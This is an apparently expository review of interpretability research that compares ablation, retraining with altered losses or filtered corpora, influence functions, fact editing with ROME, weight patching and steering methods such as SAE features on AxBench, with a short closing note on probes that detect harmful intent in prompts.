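A method that needs less compute is to take checkpoints from ordinary training and insert the perfect attention pattern into each one. When Singh and colleagues tried this, every part they tested appeared to form suddenly. In ordinary training, each part learns slowly while the others are unfinished, and correcting the others afterwards doesn't change how much that part has learned.

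Before clamping activations, Singh and colleagues tried fixing the first layer's weights to those of a fully trained model. The second layer learned much faster when those weights came from a model with the same seed as its own than from one with a different seed, although both first layers worked. The second layer has to learn which directions to read from, and its random starting weights fit some first layers better than others. Clamping activations avoids this problem, but their clamp on the first layer also makes the task a little easier, because it keeps apart two signals that the network would normally have to separate. The study used small models on an artificial task, so it explains how this circuit can form but not whether a language model needs it.

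### Training that discourages copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested that in 1-billion-parameter models. Their early attempts show how hard it is to remove a mechanism that is useful on the training data. When they penalised the induction attention pattern on the training text, the pattern weakened but the model could still copy, because it had learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position. They also tried resetting a head to random weights whenever its prefix-matching score went above 0.3. The 160-million-parameter model kept training but ended up with about three times as many induction heads as usual. When they also reset the optimiser state for those heads, training stalled.

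They then changed the incentive. Their method, called HAPAX, leaves the text as it is but doesn't count the loss on tokens that an induction head could predict. A token $x_j$ is left out if the same pair of tokens occurred earlier in the text:

$$(x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \quad \text{for some } i < j$$

For example, after "Mr Dursley" has appeared once, later occurrences of "Dursley" after "Mr" don't count toward the training loss. This rule excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens. The baseline used the same Pythia recipe and seed with the normal loss.

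At step 5,000, the HAPAX model was much worse at copying than the baseline, predicting repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy compared with 93.7%. A control model whose loss ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, reached 93.5%, so the drop comes from which tokens the loss ignored, not how many. At some point during the full 19,900 steps, 12 of the baseline's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with one in the HAPAX model.

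Few-shot learning on abstractive tasks still developed. The table gives average accuracy over 34 tasks, first with ordinary examples and then with examples chosen so that the right answer never appears among them. The strict version of HAPAX also ignores near-repetitions, such as the same word with an added space, and leaves out 52.5% of the tokens.

| Examples in the prompt | Baseline, 1B | HAPAX, 1B | Strict HAPAX, 1B | Baseline, 2.8B | HAPAX, 2.8B |
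|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.6 | 19.5 | 10.9 | 23.0 | 25.2 |
| Right answer excluded | 15.1 | 22.1 | 12.8 | 18.4 | 30.3 |

As expected, HAPAX sharply reduced accuracy on extractive tasks. Accuracy in choosing the first of three listed items fell from 94.9% in the 1-billion-parameter baseline to 19.1%.

HAPAX's lead in the second row probably doesn't reflect better in-context learning. The tokens still counted in its loss are exactly those where copying the earlier continuation would be wrong. Once "Mr Dursley" has appeared, for instance, the loss counts "Mr Potter" but not another "Mr Dursley". So HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also rewards the model for avoiding repetition. In the HAPAX model, six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the logit of the token they would be expected to copy, compared with two in the baseline.

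HAPAX's tendency to avoid earlier answers helps when the right answer is never among them and hurts when it is. In one task, the model must name the instrument a musician plays, and there are only four possible answers. With ordinary examples, the baseline scored 23.9%, about chance, and HAPAX scored 1.4%. The evidence supports the conclusion that abstractive few-shot learning can develop with much less copying, but not that copying holds it back.

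### Where ablation and retraining disagree

The two kinds of evidence agree about copying. Yin and Steinhardt found that the token-loss difference depends more on induction heads than on FV heads, and HAPAX removes the sudden rise in that difference. When Şahin and colleagues measured the difference only on tokens that couldn't be copied, the rise disappeared from the baseline too, and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. So the sudden improvement that Olsson and colleagues observed seems to have been mostly an improvement in copying. This limits what we can conclude from the smeared-key experiment, which used the same measure.

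Ablation and retraining results also both indicate that abstractive few-shot tasks don't depend much on specialised induction heads. This conflicts with Crosbie and Shutova's claim that induction heads are fundamental to few-shot learning, but their results are consistent with the HAPAX results if trained models use copying mainly to pick a label from the examples. On the classification tasks in the HAPAX study, the 1-billion-parameter baseline scored 39.2% with ordinary examples and only 4.7% when the right label was missing from them. Part of that drop occurs because examples that all carry wrong labels are misleading.

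Previous-token heads provide a clearer example of training producing a different mechanism for the same task. In the HAPAX study, ablating the top two of these heads brought the baseline model's accuracy close to zero. The same ablation reduced accuracy less in the HAPAX model, and less still in the strict version. A model trained with a different objective can therefore depend less on these heads for few-shot learning, so results from the baseline alone would make them look more necessary than they are.

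The results also count against a strong version of the stepping-stone idea, in which a model must first have a large group of strong induction heads. FV heads still developed under HAPAX, and ablating them still harmed abstractive tasks. When the examples excluded the right answer, accuracy started to rise at about the same time as in the baseline.

A weaker version of the claim could still be true, because the HAPAX model kept some ability to copy. Weak induction may be almost impossible to prevent. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a trained layer, which carried previous-token information, and patched it into an untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, even though the later heads were untrained.

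### Cost, seeds and side effects on training

In the HAPAX study, each training run took about 576 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s for a 1-billion-parameter model and about 1,344 for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Singh and colleagues could try many clamps because each run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. They estimate that a clamped training step takes about three times as much computation as the same check on a saved checkpoint, though clamped networks need fewer steps.

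Retraining takes a lot of compute, which limits the number of seeds. The main HAPAX comparison has one run per arm, and its significance tests only account for the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs. Şahin and colleagues added two more seeds at 1 billion parameters, using different hardware and number formats from the main runs. They trained both arms under the new conditions, so each new pair is still a fair comparison. Eight and nine heads passed the 80% mark in the two new baselines, compared with one and two in the HAPAX models. Abstractive accuracy again rose at similar times in both arms.

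A change to training can also affect learning in ways unrelated to the target mechanism. When Singh and colleagues forced one first-layer head to attend to the previous token, training went much as usual, but forcing all eight to do so slowed it severely, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time a simplified transformer takes to form an induction head grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length would make it take about four times as long. If two models being compared were trained with different context lengths, that difference alone could therefore affect their induction heads.

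One successful run without a mechanism is enough to show that learning the task doesn't require it. Side effects matter most when the retrained model fails, because the mechanism may be necessary or the change may have made training worse in general. For example, strict HAPAX's lower scores could come from the further loss of copying or from ignoring more than half of the training tokens. The random control doesn't show which explanation is right, because it ignored only 31.7% of tokens and stopped at step 5,000. A control that ignored a random 52.5% of tokens for the whole run would separate the two explanations.

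## Retraining with the data changed

HAPAX changed which tokens counted in the loss, but researchers can instead change the training text. In filtered-corpus training, they remove every sentence that contains some pattern, train the same model again on the rest, and test whether it can still handle the pattern. If it can, it must have learned from indirect evidence, meaning sentences that lack the pattern but share something with it. In a chapter on the method in *Finding Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet (2024) concludes that language models can generalise in this way.

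### "A beautiful five days"

English normally puts a number before an adjective ("five beautiful days") and doesn't allow "a" before a plural noun. "A beautiful five days" breaks both rules but is still acceptable. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) found 2,448 examples of this construction in the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus, in about 0.02% of its utterances. They removed every example, repeated other utterances to keep the number of tokens the same, and trained small 12-layer transformers with three seeds per condition.

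The test used 2,027 new examples that people had rated as clearly acceptable. The model had to score each one above four faulty versions, which had the wrong word order or lacked the article, the adjective or the number. The score was the phrase's log-probability, adjusted for how common its words are and for its length. Models trained on data that included the construction got about 70% right, and models trained without it got 47%.

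A better benchmark for chance on this test is 20%, because a model that gave the five versions random scores would rank the correct one first that often. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25% by treating the test as four independent coin flips, but the four comparisons aren't independent because they all involve the same correct phrase. The filtered models still score far above 20%.

Another control replaced the construction with an ungrammatical order, as in "ninety whopping a pages". Models trained on this text scored 37% on a test of the fake construction and about 43% on the matching test of the real one. They had never seen the real construction, so something in the rest of English must have helped them learn it.

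To find out which related patterns help a model learn the construction, Misra and Mahowald removed them from the training data along with the construction itself. Removing phrases that treat a quantity as a single thing, such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way", made unseen examples of the construction clearly less likely. Removing phrases like "the usual forty dollars" had almost no effect, although they look more like the construction. Removing 571,874 random utterances as a control did less damage than removing the phrases that treat a quantity as a single thing.

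In the corpus, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers do. Removing enough text to make the two equally common also hurt the models badly, and this was one of the largest effects. So what the models still learn from the filtered text is probably partly a superficial pattern in which words follow "a" and partly something more abstract about quantities.

### "Let alone"

*Unpacking Let Alone* (Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) used the same corpus and model design to study "let alone", a rarer construction that occurs fewer than 300 times. "Let alone" has more restrictions than "and". It normally needs a negative, so "Max could lift the red box let alone the blue box" is wrong. It also can't join two full clauses or appear in a sentence that starts "It is the red box let alone ...".

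The tests measured whether each of these changes hurt a sentence with "let alone" more than the same sentence with "and". A model had to pass with the colours in both orders, so chance is roughly 25%. Another test was about meaning. If Max couldn't lift the red box, let alone the blue one, the blue box should be heavier.

| Removed from training | Sentences removed | Full clauses | "It is ..." | Negative | Meaning |
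|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 88.1% | 96.5% | 98.6% | 4.9% |
| "Let alone", "much less", "never mind", "not to mention" | 2,312 | 97.6% | 93.7% | 91.9% | 9.3% |
| The same, plus "more than" and "less than" | about 70,000 | 92.1% | 88.9% | 84.9% | 11.2% |
| Every "let" | about 165,000 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 71.8% | 1.8% |
| Every "alone" | about 16,000 | 0.0% | 5.0% | 85.5% | 3.8% |
| Every "let" and "alone" | about 180,000 | 0.0% | 7.7% | 62.9% | 6.4% |

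Models trained without seeing the "let alone" construction still learned most of its grammar, but they no longer showed this knowledge on two of the three tests when either "let" or "alone" was removed from the corpus. Apparently they use what they learn about the two words in other sentences.

A model that has never seen either word still scores 62.9% on the negative test, so much of the original 98.6% could come from something other than knowledge of those words. Scivetti and colleagues suspect that "and" itself fits slightly badly in negative sentences, which could explain part of the score.

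No version of the model learned the meaning, although GPT-4.1, a much larger model, got 94% when asked directly. The small models' 4.9% is well below chance, which suggests a consistent bias, possibly toward a second sentence that names the boxes in the same order as the first.

Each condition had only two seeds. The reported margins of error, at most 1.3 points, are about the size expected from the number of test items alone, so they give little information about variation between training runs. The rise from 88.1% to 97.6% after filtering could easily be due to such variation.

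### Evidence that the filter misses

Filtered-corpus training only works if the filter is thorough. If it misses a few hundred examples, the model may learn from those, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that it learned from indirect evidence.

Misra and Mahowald checked their filter by hand, and in the final round it caught 17 of 18 examples of the construction. To test whether missed examples could matter, they assumed the filter had missed 300 in the whole corpus. They then planted 300 examples of an ungrammatical version in the filtered text to see whether the models would learn it. Accuracy barely changed on either the planted version or the real construction.

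This is a good control, but it assumes both versions are equally easy to learn. The rest of English supports "a beautiful five days" but not the planted version, so 300 missed examples of the real construction might have helped more than the planted examples did.

Even a perfect filter leaves ordinary word statistics in the training data. A model could score modestly above chance because certain words tend to appear near each other, without having generalised in any interesting sense.

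### Inserting new words

Researchers can avoid the problem of missed examples by adding evidence instead of removing it. In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) invented words that were not in the corpus, so they knew exactly how often each one appeared in training. They inserted sentences containing these words between 0 and 100 times into 16 million words of Wikipedia and trained a small BERT-style model on the result.

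Suppose the test is whether the model prefers "<wug> has devoted herself" to "<wug> has devoted himself". The inserted sentence could be:

- Direct evidence: the correct test sentence itself.
- Lexically indirect evidence: the same structure with other words, such as "<wug> is painting herself".
- Syntactically indirect evidence: a different structure that still gives the answer away, such as "<wug> judges her work".

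The models learned all seven grammatical patterns from direct evidence, at different speeds. Evidence that differed only in its words helped with about half of them. Evidence with a different structure rarely helped, and it made performance worse on one pattern. In that case, the models saw a new verb whose object came earlier in the sentence, as in "what no prey can <wug>", and seem to have learned that nothing should follow the verb.

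Indirect evidence looks less effective here than in the filtering studies, but the tasks differ. After filtering, a model has still seen all the words in "a beautiful five days" in training and is tested on a new arrangement of them. In the insertion study, it has to infer the gender or grammar of an unknown word from a few sentences, with less than a fifth as much training text. The direct condition is also easy to pass, since a model can memorise the test sentence.

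Controlling the evidence meant using unnatural words, each a single new symbol with no recognisable parts. When Oba and colleagues used made-up words with normal spelling and plural endings, the models scored between 81% and 91% on three agreement tests without seeing any inserted sentences. The final "s" was probably enough for the models to identify a word as plural.

### Estimating the influence of each sentence

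In both designs, a researcher has to guess in advance which sentences might matter. Influence functions instead estimate the effect of every training sentence from one trained model. Let $f$ be a measure of the model's behaviour, $q$ the gradient of $f$ with respect to the model's weights, and $g_i$ the gradient of the loss on sentence $i$. The estimated change in $f$ from removing that sentence and retraining is

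$$\frac{1}{N}\, q^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

where $N$ is the number of training sentences and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. $H$ describes how firmly the rest of the data holds the weights in place. In a model with one weight, if $q = 3$, $g_i = 0.4$, $H = 2$ and $N = 1{,}000$, removing the sentence should raise $f$ by 0.0006.

The formula approximates retraining well when the loss is bowl-shaped and training has reached the bottom. Neither condition holds for a language model, and $H$ is so large that researchers have to approximate it rather than invert it directly. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether the scores predict the effect of retraining.

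Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested influence scores by retraining. They trained five 67-million-parameter transformers on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and scored every sentence for its influence on 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside the direct evidence, removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences from the rest, and retrained from the same starting weights with the same data order.

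Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 patterns and all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences that only shared vocabulary with the test lowered accuracy less. So did removing 60,000 sentences of direct evidence, where there were enough of them, but the team chose those sentences at random, so the comparison doesn't show that indirect evidence matters more than direct evidence.

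The removed sentences were also fairly specific to their pattern. Removing a pattern's own sentences lowered performance on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another pattern's sentences lowered it by 0.3.

The largest drops should be interpreted with some caution because they mostly occurred on patterns that the models had barely learned. On one of these, the original models scored 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The team used some of the test pairs to choose which sentences to remove, then measured accuracy on other pairs built from the same templates. For weak patterns, removal may only have shifted the models' preferences about those templates. The team also did not check by hand how much direct evidence the filters had missed.

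The retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours for 270 small models, which explains the appeal of a cheap estimate.

### Tracing an attention head to its training data

The measure $f$ can also describe a component. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) applies the formula to the weights of a single attention head and uses $f$ to measure how well that head does its job. For an induction head, a natural choice for $f$ is the prefix-matching score. A training example then gets a high score if learning from it should change the head's weights in a way that improves matching.

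One study scored all the training data from the period in which induction heads form in four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters. It then repeated that period of training with the original settings and data order. In one arm, it discarded the gradients from the highest-scoring examples, at most 10% of the total. In another, it used those examples twice. Discarding the gradients delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating the examples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same to random examples had a negligible effect. The method also worked for previous-token heads.

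Many of the top examples are XML, LaTeX, database records, and strings that repeat the same four letters, which people would normally call junk. These examples make sense for an induction head, which copies earlier sequences. Examples chosen for one induction head also affected the others.

The high-scoring examples change how fast the heads form, but Chen and colleagues' results don't support their claim that the examples are necessary. The heads eventually reached similar scores whether training skipped the examples or used them twice. Even when training skipped a random 95% of the data in this period, induction scores still rose noticeably. Plenty of other text can also produce the heads, but more slowly.

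In-context learning, measured by a variant of the token-loss difference, rose and fell with the heads. Chen and colleagues consider this direct causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning. However, the experiment changed the training text, which affects the whole model. Repetitive text could teach a model to use earlier context in several ways at once, and the team acknowledges that confounders remain possible. The experiment also provides little evidence about abstractive few-shot tasks, since the HAPAX results suggest that this measure mostly reflects copying.

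The team also asked another language model to describe the patterns in the top examples and write programs that generate more of them. Adding this artificial text raised the induction score at the end of the period from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest model and from 0.508 to 0.558 in the largest. Text based on the largest model's own top examples raised its score only to 0.521, so a small model may be good enough to choose the data.

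Chen and colleagues calculated scores for models with 1 and 7 billion parameters but did not retrain them. The method also counts only an example's direct effect on the chosen head, so an example that helps an induction head by improving the previous-token head it depends on would get too low a score.

### Data diversity and symbolic mechanisms

The variety of the data can matter as well as its content. Misra and Mahowald found that models accepted new examples of the construction they studied more readily when the training examples used many different adjectives and nouns. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested whether variety also changes the model's internal mechanism.

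Their models saw a three-token example of a rule and had to complete a second sequence by the same rule. In "lamp cup cup, tree dog", the rule is ABB and the answer is "dog". In "lamp cup lamp, tree dog", the rule is ABA and the answer is "tree". They say a model has a symbolic mechanism if it represents the role A or B separately from the token that fills it.

To measure this, they averaged the residual stream at the example's third token over 1,000 prompts for each rule. Call the averages $\hat{e}_A$ for ABA and $\hat{e}_B$ for ABB. On a new ABA prompt, they replaced the activation $z$ at that position with

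$$z - \hat{e}_A + \hat{e}_B$$

in every layer at once. The flip rate is how often the model then gave the answer that ABB requires, or the reverse for ABB prompts. The averages come from other tokens, so a high flip rate means that the model represents the rule in much the same way whatever the tokens are.

| What varied | Less diverse | Flip rate | More diverse | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
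| Training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Tokens that only ever fill one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |
| Vocabulary | 100 tokens | 5% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

Some rows are weaker evidence than others. With 200 training examples, the models failed completely on new prompts, so a low flip rate only confirms that they hadn't learned the task. The ten rules used five-token examples instead of three-token ones, so both the number of rules and the length of the examples changed.

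The second row is the strongest evidence. Those models were all almost perfect on prompts like their training data, but they solved the task in different ways. If each token always fills the same role in training, a model can memorise the roles. Models trained this way with a vocabulary of 100 failed when the researchers swapped the roles at test time.

To compare vocabulary sizes, Li and Webb measured the flip rate when each model first reached 95% accuracy. When they kept training the models with vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate eventually rose sharply in those models too. So a smaller vocabulary delayed the mechanism but didn't prevent it.

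Attention wasn't needed for a flip rate of 100%, since a network made only of MLP layers also reached it in all five runs. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the intervention had to change the MLP network's whole hidden state, which has no separate stream for each position.

On a second task, matching names to attributes, tying tokens to one role again lowered the flip rate, though only from 100% to 44%. Li and Webb conclude that data diversity is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms. That's plausible for small networks on artificial tasks. But while these transformers recognised the rule in a similar way to the large language models that researchers have studied, they applied it by a different method.

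### Testing influence scores against filtering

Dai and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues, removed the data that the scores identified and found that it mattered. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, first used filtering to establish which data mattered and then checked whether the scores identified it.

One study trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that had a given property. It kept only the test questions that the model trained on the full data answered correctly and the model trained on the filtered data got wrong. For these questions, it ranked about five million sampled sentences by how much more each supported the right answer than the wrong one, then counted how many of the top ten had the property.

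Filtering reduced accuracy more here than in the smaller studies. At 5.6 billion tokens, removing words like "anymore" in their normal negative contexts cut accuracy on them from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This filter probably removes most uses of the words, and Scivetti and colleagues saw a similar drop when they removed every "let".

With the best of three approximations to $H$, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences were of the right kind for sentences like "There are few cars". The figure was up to 51% for "anymore" and for certain word orders in questions, but only 30% for reflexives like "himself". These results are far better than picking sentences at random, but BM25, a standard search formula that ranks sentences by shared words, got 100% on reflexives, probably because the right and wrong answers differed only in the reflexive.

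Many of the apparent misses are reasonable. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive but could still help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Dai and colleagues removed this kind of indirect evidence and found clear effects.

Facts were harder to trace: at most 35% of the top sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. In the models trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds mentioned only one. The scoring is somewhat strict, because sentences that mentioned only one part counted as misses, even though the filter had also removed such sentences for less common names. Filtering lowered accuracy on facts by less than 4 points, so there was also less effect to trace.

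Influence scores therefore find data that retraining shows matters, especially when researchers remove thousands of high-scoring examples together. They are much less reliable for identifying the particular sentences behind one answer. Sindlinger and colleagues used a single seed, and influence scores change between training runs, so the rankings of individual examples are even less trustworthy than these percentages suggest.

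## Whether locating a component helps to change the model

If a component matters for a behaviour, intervening on it seems the obvious way to change that behaviour. Researchers first tested this idea carefully by editing single facts.

### Editing one fact

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where to edit. Tracing pointed to early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject, so they developed ROME (rank-one model editing), which changes one matrix in one of those layers. ROME treats the MLP layer's second matrix, $W$, as a memory. The matrix receives a key vector $k$ that identifies a subject, such as Paris, and returns $Wk$, which carries information about it. Suppose a researcher wants the model to complete "Paris is located in" with "Sweden". ROME finds a vector $v^*$ that would produce this answer and replaces $W$ with

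$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

where $C$ summarises the keys of many other subjects. Multiplying by $k$ gives $W'k = v^*$, so the edited matrix returns the new vector for Paris. The change is one column times one row, which makes it a rank-one edit.

The edit also changes the outputs for other subjects to the extent that their keys overlap with the key for Paris. Suppose $C$ is the identity matrix and the key for Paris is (1, 0). The output for a subject with the key (0, 1) stays the same, but the output for a subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) shifts by 60% as much as the output for Paris. Researchers therefore check related prompts, such as "Marseille is located in", for unwanted changes.

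Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will work. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, already stated correctly. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at each of nine layers with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer. They measured success with a rewrite score, which is the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase. For example, a rise from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.49/0.98, or 50%.

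The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The last comparison is weaker than it looks. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the final one, so most of the variance was probably between the final layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

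Tracing was most informative when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, a setup that closely matches causal tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

### Why an edit can work somewhere else

Causal tracing measures where information about the answer passes through the model, but an edit succeeds wherever a change in the weights can override that information. For example, if an edit at layer 6 raises the logit of "Sweden" by 10 while layers 16 to 20 still raise the logit of "France" by 4, the model will answer "Sweden".

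Hase and colleagues proposed this explanation but did not test it directly. They also found it a little surprising, since later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, and freely swapping layers badly damages a transformer.

If the explanation is right, a successful edit is also poor evidence that the model stored the fact in the edited layer. Many studies have checked a localisation claim by changing the component and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Since ROME works at almost every layer, success at the predicted layer does little to support the claim unless the researcher also tries the others.

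Tracing may still help with other choices, such as which token to edit, since ROME works best on average at the last subject token. These results come from testing GPT-J and GPT-2 XL on short factual prompts, so they may not apply to other kinds of knowledge or to much larger models.

### Patching weights instead of activations

Intervening on the weights is a more direct way to find out which weights matter. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start with a base model and a version of it trained further to follow instructions. They copy one component's weights from the further-trained version into the base model, run both models on the same prompt, and measure how much of the difference between them disappears.

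To measure this, they first find a direction in the trained model's residual stream that represents an instruction, such as "write in capital letters". Let $F$ be the similarity between a model's activation and this direction. The score for component $c$ is

$$\frac{F(\text{base with } c\text{'s trained weights}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{trained}) - F(\text{base})}$$

If the similarity is 0.1 in the base model, 0.6 in the trained model and 0.2 after the patch, the score is 0.2.

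Patching weights and patching activations can identify different components. Suppose an early neuron in the trained model detects the instruction and a later head passes the signal on. Copying the head's activation into the base model also copies the signal, but copying only the head's weights may do nothing, because the base model has no signal for the head to pass on.

In Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching mostly picked out heads in the middle layers, while weight patching picked out neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them alone recovered little. The early neurons had larger effects in both tests. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons are a likely source of the ability and that the heads collect and route the signal. But in any sufficiency test, a head's trained weights could be essential and still score near zero if they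 depend on the trained weights of other components.

Models have too many neurons for it to be practical to patch each one exactly. For a 13-billion-parameter model, this took about 20 days of computing, compared with 28 seconds for a gradient estimate similar to attribution patching. The estimate is useful for screening, but its results need checking because the two methods agreed on only 49% of the top 1,000 neurons.

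Sun and colleagues also tested whether the scores help build a better model. Copying the top 5% of components into the base model restored a substantial part of its ability to follow instructions, and components chosen by weight patching did better than those chosen by activation patching. They then used the scores to merge models trained for code, mathematics and instruction following, taking more of each component's weights from the model in which it scored higher.

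The table compares their method with the best of six other merging methods, first on all six benchmarks and then without IFEval, a test of instruction following. The best other method can differ between the two comparisons.

| Models merged | Weight patching, all six | Best rival, all six | Weight patching, without IFEval | Best rival, without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and instructions | 37.8 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 34.8 |
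| Code and mathematics | 33.2 | 33.7 | 34.9 | 35.7 |
| Instructions and mathematics | 37.7 | 36.7 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| All three | 37.8 | 37.0 | 36.9 | 38.1 |

Weight patching had the highest average in three of the four combinations, but its whole lead comes from IFEval, which also supplied the tasks for the localisation experiments. On the other five benchmarks, another method scored higher every time. The scores therefore seem to help preserve instruction following, but there is no sign that they improve merging in general. The method can help transfer an ability but not create one, because it needs a model that already has that ability.

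### Steering vectors

Researchers can also change behaviour without touching the weights, by adding a steering vector to the activations while the model runs. The simplest way to compute one is to collect texts that contain a concept and texts that don't, and subtract the average activations:

$$w = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} h_i^{+} - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_-} h_i^{-}$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are activations from the two groups, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the group sizes. Researchers usually rescale $w$ to length 1 and then replace each activation $h$ with $h + \alpha w$.

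Suppose the averages are (4, 1) for texts about the Golden Gate Bridge and (1, 1) for other texts. The difference is (3, 0), which becomes (1, 0) after rescaling. With $\alpha = 5$, steering adds 5 to the first number at every token. A small $\alpha$ may have no effect, and a large one can make the model repeat the same word. A steering vector can also come from a probe, an SAE feature or gradient descent on examples of the desired output.

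### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any of them gives 0.

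They also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the four combinations of model and layer:

| Method | How it works | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Another language model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.894 | 0.929 |
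| LoReFT | Trains a small change to the activations | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction for both detection and steering | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, by label | Uses the feature whose description names the concept | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, by examples | Uses the feature that best detects the concept in labelled texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |
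| Probe | Trains a direction for detection only | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting steered the model best, even though the team tuned the strength of the steering vectors for each concept. With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following the instruction.

A direction can detect a concept very well and still be a poor way to make the model write about it. The probe detected concepts almost as well as the best method but was one of the worst at steering. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. ReFT-r1, which trains its direction on both tasks, steered much better.

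### Replies on behalf of SAEs

The concepts in AxBench came from automatically written descriptions of SAE features, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions account for part of the low SAE scores. When a description is wrong, even a useful feature fails, because the model writes about something other than the target concept.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) that the benchmark used the wrong features. Some features mainly respond to words in the input, and others mainly affect the words in the output, but few do both. To find features that affect the output, they list the 20 tokens that each feature's direction favours most. Then they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether any of these tokens becomes much more likely. This takes one run of the model per feature and no labelled data.

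At the two layers of Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with a high output score raised Arad and colleagues' steering scores from 0.293 to 0.546 and from 0.387 to 0.470, which are factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. The filtered scores are roughly three times the AxBench scores for SAEs at these layers (0.191 and 0.140), but the rest of that gap came from other differences in the setup.

The filter also drops concepts that have no suitable feature, whereas the other methods were applied to all 500. Even with this advantage, the SAE scores were about half the prompting scores, which were close to 1.07 at both layers.

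The output-score filter may not work equally well on every model. *From Input to Output* (2026) introduces another filter that also uses evidence about a feature's effects. On Gemma-2-2B, SAE steering with this new filter scored 23.2% higher than with no filter and 30.5% higher than with the output-score filter. If both comparisons use the same measure, steering with the output-score filter scored about 6% lower than with no filter. The score without a filter was only 0.140, so even with the new filter, SAE steering scored far below prompting.

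Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) improved the descriptions instead. They matched SAE features to the tags people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and required a minimum output score. With these labels, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench on several of the sites but remained below prompting. Removing the output-score requirement made only a modest difference, so better labels seem to account for much of the gain.

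However, tags such as "baseball" may be easier concepts than the original ones, and prompting also scored higher on them. The LoRA score came from the original concepts, so the two methods were tested on different concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model, which they think makes it less useful in products than in research.

The replies make a good case that AxBench underrated SAEs. They don't show that SAEs steer better than prompting, and the best SAE results depend either on choosing features for their effect on the output or on human labels.

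### Detecting harmful requests

SAEs have also done poorly on a practical task that involves no steering. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than probes built on SAE features did. The gap was clearest on kinds of prompt absent from the training data.

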